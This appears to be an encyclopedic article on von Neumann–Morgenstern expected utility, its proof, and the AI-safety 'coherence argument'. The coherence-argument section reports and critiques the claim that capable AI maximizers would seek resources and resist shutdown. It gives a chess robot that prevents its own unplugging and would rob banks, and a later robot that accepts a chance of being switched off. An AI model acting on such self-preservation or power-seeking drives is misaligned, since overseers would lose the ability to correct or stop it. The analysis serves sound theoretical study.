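# Von Neumann–Morgenstern lotteries and expected utility in arguments about coherent agents

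## Lotteries, preferences and the argument about coherent agents

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty, in which an agent (a person, a firm or a computer program) must pick an option without knowing what will result. The theory gives each possible result a number, its utility, and the best option is the one with the highest average utility, weighted by the probability of each result. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started instead from an agent's preferences between gambles. They showed that any agent whose preferences meet a few conditions acts as if it were maximizing the average value of a utility function.

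Since about 2007, writers on AI safety have used this result to predict what highly capable AI systems will do. In outline, they argue that a capable system does not throw away things it values, that a system that never does so acts as an expected-utility maximizer, and that most such maximizers would gather resources and resist shutdown. Critics accept the theorem but dispute the other steps in the argument.

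### Outcomes, lotteries and utilities

An outcome is one of the mutually exclusive results included in a model. In an example from von Neumann and Morgenstern, the three outcomes are getting a glass of tea, a cup of coffee or a glass of milk. A lottery is a probability distribution over the outcomes, written as a list of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. With the drinks in that order, (0.5, 0, 0.5) gives tea or milk with equal probability, and (0, 1, 0) gives coffee for certain. A surgical operation and a walk without an umbrella are also lotteries in this sense.

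Any two of the three probabilities determine the third, so each lottery over the drinks can be drawn as a different point in a triangle. Each corner is a lottery that gives one drink for certain, and points closer to that corner give that drink a higher probability.

```
               coffee
                 /\
                /  \
               /    \
              /  R   \
             /        \
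            /          \
       milk------Q-------tea
```

Q is the half-tea, half-milk lottery, midway along the bottom edge. Tossing a coin to decide between Q and certain coffee gives a mixture of the two, R = (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), which lies halfway between Q and the coffee corner. In general, the mixture pL + (1−p)M gives lottery L with probability p and lottery M otherwise, and it lies on the straight line between them, a fraction p of the way from M to L. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared it to the centre of gravity of two weights.

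A preference relation is a record of which lotteries an agent weakly prefers to which others, where "weakly prefers" means "likes at least as much". It contains no reasons and no strengths. A utility function assigns one number to each outcome, and the expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, weighted by the lottery's probabilities:

EU(L) = Σ L(o) · u(o), summed over all outcomes o.

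Suppose a drinker's utilities are 1 for tea, 0.7 for coffee and 0 for milk. Coffee for certain has an expected utility of 0.7, R has 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.6, and Q has 0.5, so the drinker chooses the coffee. If the utility of coffee were 0.3 instead, the drinks would keep the same order, but R's expected utility would fall to 0.4 while Q's stayed at 0.5, so the drinker would choose Q. An agent's choices between lotteries therefore depend on the spacing of its utilities as well as their order. In the triangle, lotteries of equal expected utility form straight parallel lines, and changing the utility of coffee tilts all of them.

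Von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed measuring the spacing between utilities from a person's choices rather than by introspection. Their method is to find the probability of tea at which a gamble between tea and milk is exactly as good to the person as coffee for certain. If that probability is 0.7, then coffee has utility 0.7 on a scale that runs from 0 for milk to 1 for tea. The ends of the scale are arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer, because adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes no choice.

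### From the St Petersburg game to the proof of 1947

Early mathematicians of gambling valued a gamble by multiplying each prize by its probability and adding up the results. Daniel Bernoulli, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, English translation 1954), objected that this rule leaves out the circumstances of the person taking the gamble. In his example, a very poor man comes by a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The rule values the ticket at 10,000 ducats, yet the poor man would not be foolish to sell it for 9,000, and a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price.

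Bernoulli started from a problem that his cousin Nicolas had sent to the mathematician Montmort in 1713. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first throw, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on, doubling each time. Paul's average winnings are ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 and so on without end. Every term is half a ducat, so the sum is infinite. Yet Nicolas remarked that any reasonable man would gladly sell the chance for twenty ducats. The puzzle is now called the St Petersburg game, after the academy that published Bernoulli's paper.

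Bernoulli solved this by averaging utility instead of money, and supposing that an extra ducat adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns. Utility then grows as the logarithm of wealth, and the game is worth exactly two ducats to someone who owns nothing, about three to someone with ten ducats, and about six to someone with a thousand. Gabriel Cramer had reached much the same idea in a letter of 1728, using a square root instead of the logarithm, and got a value of just under three ducats.

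There was little reason to prefer either of the two curves, and no proof that anyone should average utilities in the first place. By the 1940s most economists had stopped treating utility as a measurable quantity. They could observe which of two things a person preferred, but that gives only an order. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replied that people also have preferences between gambles, and that these contain the missing information. If the preferences obey certain axioms, each outcome can be given a number so that the person prefers whichever gamble has the higher average, weighted by probability. They defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate", which makes Bernoulli's logarithm one possible utility function for money among many. The first edition of their book stated the axioms and promised a proof, which the second edition supplied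 in an appendix in 1947. Textbooks now usually give four conditions, the VNM axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence.

### Describing, computing and recommending

Calling an agent an expected-utility maximizer can mean that some utility function fits its choices, that it calculates expected utilities and acts on the results, or that it ought to maximize expected utility. This ambiguity makes it easy to prove one of these claims and then rely on another.

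The theorem shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, a utility function exists that reproduces them, but this implies nothing about how the agent makes decisions internally. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (written in 2017) with a hospital administrator called Robert, who has $100 million to spend and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If Robert succeeds, his spending fits a single price per life, apart from options too large for the money he has left. Otherwise he could save more people by moving money from one item to another. Suppose he accepts everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and refuses everything above $600,000, with nothing on offer in between. Prices of $510,000 and $590,000 both fit his behaviour. Yet Robert may think it taboo to put a price on a life, and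 may have reached this budget by rearranging his spending until he could find no further improvement.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* presents expected utility as an account of how people should decide, while granting that it predicts many of their actual decisions badly. Those failures do not refute the recommendation, since people may be choosing badly, and accurate predictions would not establish it either. Anyone who recommends expected utility has to argue that rational preferences must satisfy the axioms.

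If one utility function fits everything a program will choose, that function predicts the program's choices whether or not the program stores it anywhere. In principle, then, a utility function that only describes the choices is enough to forecast AI behaviour. An engineer who hopes to find the goals inside a system and edit them also needs the system to compute its choices using that function.

### The coherence argument in outline

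The coherence argument is meant to show that a capable agent will fit the description, and that an agent that fits it will act in ways people have reason to worry about. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) and developed it in *The basic AI drives* (2008). The full argument runs as follows, with the titles of the sections that examine each step.

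1. Capable agents avoid dominated strategies. A dominated strategy is worse than another available one in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. See *Money pumps and the case for transitivity and independence*.
2. An agent whose preferences over lotteries break any of the four VNM axioms will, in some situation, follow a dominated strategy. See *Money pumps and the case for transitivity and independence* for the two axioms in that title, and *Agents without complete or continuous preferences* for the others.
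3. Capable agents therefore satisfy all four axioms (they are "VNM-coherent"), and by the theorem they rank lotteries by expected utility. See *From four axioms to a utility function* for the proof, and *Testing whether language models have coherent preferences* for evidence from existing systems.
4. To choose a policy, meaning a rule for what to do after each possible history of observations and actions, is to choose a lottery over outcomes. Capable agents therefore act as expected-utility maximizers. See *How a policy becomes a lottery, and which lotteries an agent can achieve*, *Where the probabilities come from* and *What counts as an outcome*.
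5. Under most utility functions, an agent can expect more utility if it has more resources and keeps running. See *Counting which achievable lotteries most utility functions favour*.
6. Capable agents are therefore likely to seek resources and resist shutdown. See *What the expected-utility framing establishes about AI agents*, which takes the chain as a whole.

Omohundro expected agents to become coherent through self-improvement. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk given in March 2008, describes an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, wasting time and energy, without ever reaching a state it likes better. Economic competition and natural selection put agents with such preferences at a disadvantage, but only where a rival is already exploiting them. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself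 has a motive to look for all its weaknesses, including those nobody has yet exploited, and to fix the ones it can fix without too much effort. Omohundro also expected such a system to write out its utility function explicitly and guard it against alteration. This claim about what the system computes goes well beyond the description the theorem provides.

The standard illustration of the last two steps is a chess robot, which Omohundro (2013) used at length in *Rational agents have universal drives*. Its utility function rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so preventing anyone from unplugging it raises expected utility. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors. The utility function does not penalize breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. Omohundro called these tendencies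 "drives", meaning that a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. As remedies, he proposed utility functions with prosocial terms and a legal system able to restrain machines, so he did not conclude that every possible maximizer must be dangerous.

Yudkowsky's version relies less on the machine repairing itself and more on what human observers could detect. Perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, and a very capable system might still act on circular preferences somewhere. But if people can't spot the flaw, the system will look coherent to them, and they may as well model it that way. Yudkowsky also relies on a family of theorems that includes the 1947 result, and says the essay's own demonstrations are intuitive arguments, not proofs. He provisionally concludes that expected utility is the obvious default guess about how an advanced machine would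 look from outside, at least approximately. He leaves the steps about resources and shutdown to other articles.

In a weaker form of the argument, agents face pressure to become coherent but don't have to become so. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, describes this pressure as perhaps so slight that it often makes no difference. The pressure can change an agent without outside help only if the agent can notice the inconsistency, stands to lose enough from it to make it a priority, treats the loss as a reason to become coherent, and can alter its own preferences. Its creators could also alter them, but they would mostly be trying to make its preferences match their own.

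Lionel Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (September 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field, still uses this reasoning. It states the theorem for lotteries over trajectories, which are complete records of what happens to an agent and its surroundings, and gives two reasons to expect agents to behave this way. The first is that an agent with cyclic preferences pays to trade its way round the cycle and ends up poorer, so over time competition may favour agents that a utility function models well, even if nobody designed them to have one. The second, newer reason is that developers now train AI agents mainly by reinforcement learning, which scores an agent's actions with a numerical reward and so builds an objective into the training process. Levine warns in a footnote that a trained agent often does not adopt that reward as its own goal, and considers the classical picture's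 assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback. The survey's discussion of the theorem stops at step 4 and makes no claim about resources or shutdown.

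## From four axioms to a utility function

When there are finitely many outcomes, the proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem fits on a page and uses nothing harder than weighted averages. Following it closely shows where each axiom is used, and so where the proof fails for an agent that violates that axiom.

L ≽ M means the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M. L ~ M means the agent is indifferent between them, so L ≽ M and M ≽ L both hold. L ≻ M means the agent strictly prefers L, so L ≽ M holds but M ≽ L does not.

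### The four axioms

Completeness requires an answer to every comparison:

for all L and M, L ≽ M or M ≽ L (or both).

Under the completeness axiom, a customer choosing between tea and coffee must prefer the tea, prefer the coffee or be indifferent between them. A graduate who can't rank a career in medicine against one in music, but doesn't consider them equally good either, violates the axiom.

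Transitivity links comparisons to each other:

if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.

A tenant who likes the first flat at least as much as the second, and the second at least as much as the third, has to like the first at least as much as the third.

Continuity says that every lottery between a better one and a worse one has a break-even gamble:

if L ≽ M ≽ N, then pL + (1−p)N ~ M for some probability p from 0 to 1.

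Suppose a traveller can take a slow direct train or a faster route with a tight connection. Making the connection means dinner at home, and missing it means a night in the station. The traveller takes the faster route if the connection is nearly certain and the slow train if it is hopeless. According to the continuity axiom, the two routes are equally good at some probability in between. This rules out outcomes so terrible that no chance of them, however small, is worth accepting for an ordinary gain. Many people would describe death that way, but they accept a small risk of it when they cross a busy road to buy a sandwich.

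Independence says that adding the same extra possibility to both sides of a comparison doesn't change the answer:

for every N and every p with 0 < p ≤ 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N.

Suppose a diner prefers soup to salad, and the waiter warns that the kitchen may close, in which case everyone gets bread whatever they ordered. The diner should still order the soup, because the order matters only if the kitchen stays open, and in that case the diner prefers soup. This axiom, independence, is the most disputed of the four, and many people violate it in a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais (see *Money pumps and the case for transitivity and independence*).

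The axiom would be useless without the condition that p is above 0. At p = 0 both mixtures are N, which is as good as itself, so the "if and only if" would make every L as good as every M. Abramowitz (2025) makes this mistake in *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* by allowing the third lottery to have a weight of 1. Taken literally, that version of the axiom fits only agents that are indifferent between all lotteries. Nothing in the paper depends on the mistake, but a similar one matters more in one of the computer-checked proofs discussed below.

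The notation also contains an assumption that isn't among the four axioms. A lottery specifies only the probabilities of final outcomes, so a coin toss followed by a second coin toss counts as the same lottery as a single draw with a one in four chance of each result. Preferences over lotteries therefore can't reflect someone's enjoyment of the suspense of the second toss. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged this, writing that a specific utility of gambling could not be formulated "free of contradiction on this level".

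### The proof

The theorem states that if an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms, there is a utility function u such that L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). The proof replaces every lottery with an equally good gamble between the best and worst outcomes, because such gambles are easy to rank.

Let A be tea, B coffee and C milk, with each lottery's probabilities listed in that order. Suppose the drinker from the previous section finds coffee for certain exactly as good as a 0.7 chance of tea and a 0.3 chance of milk.

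Step 1 is to find a best and a worst outcome. Completeness makes every pair of outcomes comparable, and transitivity rules out cycles, so a finite set of outcomes has a best member A and a worst member C, possibly tied with others. If A ~ C, all outcomes are equally good, independence makes all lotteries equally good too, and any constant utility function works. The remaining steps assume A ≻ C.

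*Step 2: A higher chance of the best outcome is better.* Let G(p) be the gamble pA + (1−p)C. We must show that G(p) ≻ G(q) whenever p > q.

Start with q = 0, where G(q) is just C for certain. Since A ≻ C, mixing both sides with C gives pA + (1−p)C ≻ pC + (1−p)C, which is G(p) ≻ C. (Independence preserves strict preference because it works in both directions.)

Now let q be above 0. G(q) is itself a mixture of G(p) and C, with weight q/p on G(p). For example, a coin toss between G(0.7) and a glass of milk gives a 0.35 chance of tea. Since G(p) ≻ C, mixing both sides with G(p) gives

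G(p) = (1−q/p)G(p) + (q/p)G(p) ≻ (1−q/p)C + (q/p)G(p) = G(q).

*Step 3: give each outcome a number.* Every outcome o lies between A and C, so by continuity there is some p with o ~ G(p). There is only one such p, because if there were two, transitivity would make two different gambles between A and C equally good, which step 2 rules out. Let u(o) be this probability. Then u(A) = 1, u(C) = 0, and for the drinker u(B) = 0.7. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed measuring utility this way, and the axioms guarantee that the measurement always has exactly one answer.

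*Step 4: substitute.* Take any lottery L, and any outcome o in it that is neither A nor C. L is a mixture of o, with weight L(o), and everything else in the lottery. By independence, replacing o with the equally good gamble G(u(o)) leaves the whole lottery exactly as good as before. Do this for one outcome after another until only A and C are left. Each outcome has then contributed L(o) · u(o) to the chance of A, so the total chance of A is

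Σ L(o) · u(o) = EU(L).

Hence L ~ G(EU(L)).

*Step 5.* Any two lotteries L and M are as good as G(EU(L)) and G(EU(M)), respectively. By step 2, whichever of these two has the higher chance of A is better, so by transitivity L and M rank in the same order.

For example, the lottery (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) gives a 0.5 chance of tea, a 0.2 chance of coffee and a 0.3 chance of milk. Coffee for certain is as good as (0.7, 0, 0.3), so the 0.2 chance of coffee can be replaced with a 0.14 chance of tea and a 0.06 chance of milk. The lottery is therefore as good as (0.64, 0, 0.36). The drinker chooses coffee for certain over the lottery because a 0.7 chance of tea is better than a 0.64 chance when the only alternative is milk.

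The axioms are such strong assumptions that, once we know which drink is best and which is worst, a single break-even probability determines the drinker's choice between any two of infinitely many lotteries. With n outcomes, n − 2 such probabilities are enough.

Conversely, any agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms. Completeness and transitivity hold because any two real numbers can be compared and their order is transitive. Independence holds because the expected utility of pL + (1−p)N is pEU(L) + (1−p)EU(N), so the term for N cancels when two such mixtures are compared. Continuity holds because the break-even probability solves a linear equation. The axioms therefore describe exactly the agents that maximize expected utility, so anyone who thinks a rational agent can fail to do so must reject an axiom or deny that the agent's options are lotteries in this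 sense.

### What goes wrong without each axiom

Without transitivity, step 1 can fail. Omohundro's driver has circular preferences among three cities, so there is no best city to put at the top of the scale.

Step 1 also needs completeness, since otherwise the search for a best outcome may end with two candidates that the agent can't compare. Incomplete preferences can also cause trouble in step 3. A drinker might rank tea above coffee and coffee above milk, choose coffee over a gamble between tea and milk if the chance of tea is below 0.6, choose the gamble if the chance is above 0.8, and have no view in between. The proof needs a single number for coffee, but these preferences give only a range. They also violate continuity in the form given above. *Agents without complete or continuous preferences* describes what can replace the single utility function.

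Without continuity, steps 1 and 2 still work but step 3 fails. Suppose the drinker has a deadly allergy to milk, and so always picks the lottery with the lowest chance of milk, looking at the chance of tea only to break ties. These preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. But the drinker prefers tea for certain to coffee, and coffee to any gamble between tea and milk that has some chance of milk. No gamble between tea and milk is exactly as good as coffee, so coffee has no utility on this scale.

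Without independence, steps 2 and 4 can both fail. For example, a drinker might score a lottery by its average utility minus twice its variance (the average squared distance from that average). Investors use similar rules. The scores give a complete, transitive and continuous ranking. Yet a one in four chance of tea, with milk otherwise, has an average of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875, so it scores −0.125, while milk for certain scores 0. This drinker prefers milk for certain to milk with a chance of getting tea instead, which contradicts step 2. If the penalty were only half the variance, step 2 would hold, but step 4 would still fail, because replacing coffee with an equally good gamble inside a larger lottery changes how spread out the results are.

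The proof also assumes finitely many outcomes. An agent that always prefers more money has no best outcome, even if its preferences satisfy the axioms. The theorem still holds in this case if each lottery involves only finitely many outcomes, but proving it takes some extra work.

### How much the numbers mean

Setting A to 1 and C to 0 was a choice, and stretching or shifting the scale changes no decision. The proof also shows that no other change is allowed. Suppose that some other utility function v reproduces the agent's preferences. Each outcome o is as good as a u(o) chance of A and C otherwise, so the two must have the same expected utility under v as well:

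v(o) = u(o) · v(A) + (1−u(o)) · v(C) = v(C) + (v(A) − v(C)) · u(o).

So v is u multiplied by the positive number v(A) − v(C) and shifted by v(C).

If tea has utility 5 and milk has utility 1, coffee must have utility 1 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.8. A value of 3.5 would keep the drinks in the same order but describe a different drinker, who finds coffee only as good as a 0.625 chance of tea and a 0.375 chance of milk. That drinker would be indifferent between coffee and the lottery (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), while the original drinker prefers coffee. Every permitted change of scale preserves the ratio between gaps in utility, so the gap from tea to coffee is always three sevenths of the gap from coffee to milk.

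Claims that depend on the choice of scale, such as that one outcome is "twice as good" as another or has "negative utility", have no basis in the agent's preferences. More importantly, the theorem provides no way to compare two agents' utilities. If Ann and Ben both have utility 1 for tea and 0 for milk, and there is one cup of each to share, their utilities add up to 1 whoever gets the tea. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by 10 leaves his choices unchanged, but the sum becomes 10 if he gets the tea and stays at 1 if Ann does. Adding utilities across people therefore requires an assumption beyond the theorem about how to match their scales.

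The numbers don't measure intensity of feeling either. Ben might be desperate for tea or barely care, but if he ranks the lotteries the same way in both cases, his utilities are the same. A utility of 0.7 for coffee describes which gambles the drinker would accept. It doesn't mean that coffee gives 70 per cent of the pleasure of tea. Readers often confuse this kind of utility with that of Jeremy Bentham, for whom the word meant happiness. *VNM expected utility theory* warns against this confusion and argues that sharing utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense means sharing power rather than welfare.

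### Why the indifference lines are straight and parallel

Independence makes the triangle's lines of equally good lotteries straight. If L ~ M, then mixing both sides with M gives pL + (1−p)M ~ M, so every point on the segment between L and M is as good as the ends. The drinker finds coffee for certain as good as S = (0.7, 0, 0.3), so every lottery on the segment between them is equally good too.

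Independence also makes the indifference lines parallel. A coin toss between coffee and milk gives H = (0, 0.5, 0.5), and one between S and milk gives T = (0.35, 0, 0.65). Since coffee ~ S, independence gives H ~ T.

```
             coffee
               /\
              / .\
             /  . \
            /    . \
           /     .  \
          H       .  \
         / .      .   \
        /  .      .    \
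       /   .       .    \
      /     .      .     \
 milk-------T-------S------tea
```

H is halfway from milk to coffee, and T is halfway from milk to S. The small triangle in the left corner is a half-size copy of the larger one, so the line from H to T is parallel to the line from coffee to S. The same argument works for any mixing probability and any third lottery, so all the indifference lines in the triangle have the same slope. Step 2 orders the lines, with better lotteries towards the tea corner.

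The slope depends on the utility of coffee. If that utility were 0.3 instead of 0.7, S would lie to the left of centre and all the lines would lean the other way. An agent that breaks independence can have curved lines, or straight ones that fan out across the triangle. The triangle is useful for testing the axiom because, if independence holds, choices made in one corner predict choices in another.

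### Risk aversion as curvature

The only scale for drinks is the utility constructed in the proof. Amounts of money also have a natural scale, so it makes sense to plot utility against money and look at the shape of the curve.

Suppose the prizes are $100, $50 and nothing instead of tea, coffee and milk, with the same utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0. A coin toss for $100 pays $50 on average, but its expected utility is only 0.5, so this person would rather have $50 for certain. They value $50 as much as a 70 per cent chance of $100, which pays $70 on average. On a graph, the utility of $50 lies above the straight line from nothing to $100, so the curve gets flatter as it rises. Such a curve is called concave, and a person who has one is risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a sure sum to any gamble with the same average payout. If the utility of $50 were 0.3, the curve would bend the other way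 and the person would prefer the coin toss. Someone who cares only about the average payout has a straight line. Changing the scale of utility stretches or shifts the curve but can't straighten it, so risk aversion, unlike the size of the numbers, is a real feature of the preferences.

Abramowitz illustrates this with a coin flip taken from 2016 work by Peters and Gell-Mann. Heads increases the player's stake by 50 per cent, and tails reduces it by 40 per cent. Someone who stakes a whole fortune of $100 ends up with $150 or $60, an average of $105. But with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, the flip is only as good as $94.87 for certain, so the player should refuse it and would even pay about $5 to avoid it. The same player would gladly stake $20 of the $100, because that flip leads to $110 or $92, which is worth $100.60 for certain. The utility curve is almost straight over small stakes,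 so the average payout dominates, and the bend has much effect only over large stakes.

The bend may have a reason other than Bernoulli's, which was that extra money matters less to the rich. Abramowitz imagines a player who has to stake everything on the flip again and again. One head and one tail, in either order, leave 90 per cent of the starting money, so almost every player who keeps going is eventually ruined, even though the average over all players rises by 5 per cent a round. Abramowitz shows that players who want their capital to grow as fast as possible over time should maximize the average logarithm of wealth when gains and losses multiply in this way, and average wealth itself when they add. This argument is about which preferences to have, whereas the theorem takes preferences as given and fits the cautious player, the player who looks only at averages and the enthusiastic gambler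 equally well. The theorem also can't separate a dislike of risk from a declining interest in money, since the same utility number reflects both.

### Computer-checked versions of the proof

In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) proves the theorem for finite sets of outcomes in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The proof follows the route above. Li first shows that a mixture of a better and a worse lottery lies strictly between them, and that putting more weight on the better one improves the mixture. Li then proves the two facts behind the straight and parallel lines, and that each outcome has a unique break-even probability. Li builds the utility function from those probabilities and proves that it is unique up to scale and shift. Li also splits independence into one condition for strict preference and another for indifference, and proves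 that together they are equivalent to the usual two-way axiom.

The continuity axiom is wrong as printed. Instead of the break-even form, Li requires that whenever L ≽ M ≽ N and L ≻ N, some mixture of L and N is strictly better than M and another is strictly worse, with both L and N having positive probability in each mixture. This is reasonable if M lies strictly between L and N. But the condition also covers the case where M is L itself, and then it requires a mixture of L and N that is strictly better than L, which independence rules out because N is worse than L. The axioms, and therefore the theorem as printed, apply only to agents that are indifferent between all lotteries.

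Lean correctly verified that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but it was not used to check whether any interesting agent satisfies them. Li writes that the experiments checked preferences based on a utility function against all the axioms, but the printed code checks only independence. A check of continuity would have failed for any drinker with a favourite drink. The continuity axiom is easy to repair by applying it only when L ≻ M ≻ N. The proof can then treat ties between M and L or N separately, with break-even probabilities of 1 and 0 respectively.

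Li's paper also presents code for AI alignment, but the code proves less than the surrounding text suggests. It declares as an axiom, without a proof, that a reward model (a program that learns to score options from examples of people's preferences) will have complete and transitive preferences under certain conditions. The function meant to construct an agent's utilities is a placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome. So the paper gives no guarantee about any AI system.

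Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018) had already published a sound machine-checked proof of the theorem, *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, written in Isabelle, another proof assistant, with continuity in the break-even form. They prove both directions. The reverse direction rules out Li's problem, because if every utility function yields preferences that satisfy the axioms, the axioms can't exclude everyone with a preference. In a later edition of the same proof, Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026) introduce the assumptions in stages, which makes it easy to see what each one is for. Completeness, transitivity and independence are enough for step 2. They then assume a finite, non-empty set of outcomes to obtain a best and a worst outcome, and add continuity last to obtain the break-even probabilities.

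Li has since worked with Tsetlin and Wang on a different result, about when an option's value is the sum of separate values for its features. In *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026) report that an early version of one of their conditions was too strong, which they discovered by testing it on a very simple model. They also point out that a clean report from the proof checker shows only that there are no hidden extra axioms, and that a theorem can still depend on the assumptions in its own statement.

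## How a policy becomes a lottery, and which lotteries an agent can achieve

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about an agent that compares lotteries, but a robot or a trading program takes an action, sees what happens and then takes another. Step 4 of the coherence argument connects the two by treating everything the agent would do as one choice. The agent picks a policy at the start, which specifies what it will do after anything it might observe, and then follows it. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) describes this as equivalent to picking an action at every turn when setting up a planning problem. The policy and a model of how the world responds together determine the probability of every possible course of events.

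### From a policy to a probability for every trajectory

Levine writes out the calculation for a world that the agent can see only in part. At step t the world is in a hidden state zₜ. The agent receives an observation xₜ, takes an action aₜ, and the world moves to a new state. The agent's world-model has two parts: p gives the probability of each starting state, and of each observation in a given state, while T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. The policy π gives the probability of each action after the history hₜ, which is everything the agent has seen and done so far. A complete trajectory τ then has the probability

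Q(τ) = p(z₁) · ∏ p(xₜ | zₜ) · ∏ π(aₜ | hₜ) · ∏ T(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ),

where each product runs over the steps of the trajectory. In words, multiply together the probability of each thing that happens, given what came before it.

Suppose a delivery robot has to take a parcel upstairs. The lift works on 80 per cent of days, and a sign beside it is right 90 per cent of the time. The robot reads the sign and takes either the lift or the stairs, and it gets stuck if it enters a broken lift. If its policy is to follow the sign, the trajectory in which the lift works, the sign reads "working" and the robot rides up has probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.72. The last two factors are 1 because this policy always takes the lift when the sign reads "working", and a working lift always arrives. The robot takes the stairs past a working lift with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and past a broken one with probability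 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and it gets stuck with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

Adding up the trajectories that end in the same way turns the policy into a lottery over three outcomes. The robot has four policies that involve no randomizing:

| Policy | Fast delivery | Slow delivery | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the sign | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Always take the lift | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Always take the stairs | 0 | 1 | 0 |
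| Do the opposite of the sign | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.18 |

Someone who cares how the parcel got upstairs would treat each trajectory as a separate outcome instead of adding their probabilities together (see *What counts as an outcome*). The probabilities come from a model, which may be wrong about the lift (see *Where the probabilities come from*).

No agent could compare all its policies one by one unless the task were very short. With two possible observations and two actions at each step, a ten-step task has 2,046 different sequences of observations after which the agent must act. The agent therefore has 2²⁰⁴⁶ deterministic policies, a number with 616 digits. Saying that the agent makes a single choice of policy is only a way to describe all its actions taken together.

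The equivalence also depends on the agent sticking to its plan. An expected-utility maximizer that updates its beliefs correctly has no reason to depart from the best plan, because the rest of that plan is still best at every point the agent might reach. An agent that violates independence can prefer one plan at the start and another halfway through, which is how some money pumps work (see *Money pumps and the case for transitivity and independence*).

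### Visit distributions

Many formal results about AI agents use a simpler model, the Markov decision process. The agent sees the current state, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on that state and the agent's action. In the simplest version, a reward function R assigns a number to each state, and the agent tries to maximize its expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1.

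It isn't obvious where the lottery is in this model, since the agent passes through many states and collects something in each. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use the policy's visit distribution f, which has one entry for each state s:

f(s) = Σ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s at step t), summed over all steps t.

The expected reward at step t is the sum over states of P(the agent is in s at step t) · R(s). Multiplying by γᵗ, adding up the steps and swapping the order of the two sums gives

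expected return = Σ f(s) · R(s), summed over all states s.

This is the dot product of the visit distribution f with the list of rewards, which has the same form as expected utility except that the entries of f sum to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ) instead of 1. Multiplying each entry by 1−γ turns f into a lottery over states without changing how policies rank. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) interprets this lottery as the distribution of the agent's state at a random time. If the run has a probability of 1−γ of ending at each step, the rescaled entry for a state is the probability that the run ends there.

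Suppose a cleaning robot starts in the kitchen and can stay put or move to the hall, where it can again stay or move back. Let the discount factor γ be 0.5. If the robot stays in the kitchen, its discounted visits to the kitchen and hall are (2, 0). If it goes to the hall and stays there, they are (1, 1). If it goes back and forth forever, they are (4/3, 2/3). With a reward of 3 in the kitchen and 6 in the hall, the three policies have expected returns of 6, 9 and 8.

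Going back and forth can't be the only best policy, whatever the two rewards are. Its visit distribution is a mixture of 1/3 the distribution for staying in the kitchen and 2/3 the one for moving to the hall, so its return always lies between theirs or equals both. Turner and colleagues can therefore ignore visit distributions like this one when looking for optimal behaviour.

### The achievable set and rules for choosing from it

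The achievable set C contains every lottery the agent can bring about with an available policy. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, write the agent's utilities as a list u, in the same order as a lottery's probabilities. Lotteries in their framework include visit distributions and distributions over whole trajectories or over the items an agent ends up holding. A consequentialist choice rule takes C and u and returns either a lottery from C or a probability of choosing each lottery in C.

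Consider a robot with three possible outcomes: people switch it off, it completes task A, or it completes task B. In that order, let

C = {(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0.5, 0.5, 0)} and u = (0, 1, 0.4).

The robot can get any of the three outcomes for certain, or take a gamble with equal chances of being off and completing A. The expected utilities are 0 for being off, 1 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for the gamble, so a maximizer chooses A. If the sure route to A is removed, the maximizer chooses the gamble over B and accepts an even chance of ending up off. If B's utility also rises to 0.6, the maximizer chooses B instead.

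| Lottery over (off, A, B) | Expected utility if u(B) = 0.4 | Expected utility if u(B) = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0), later removed | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

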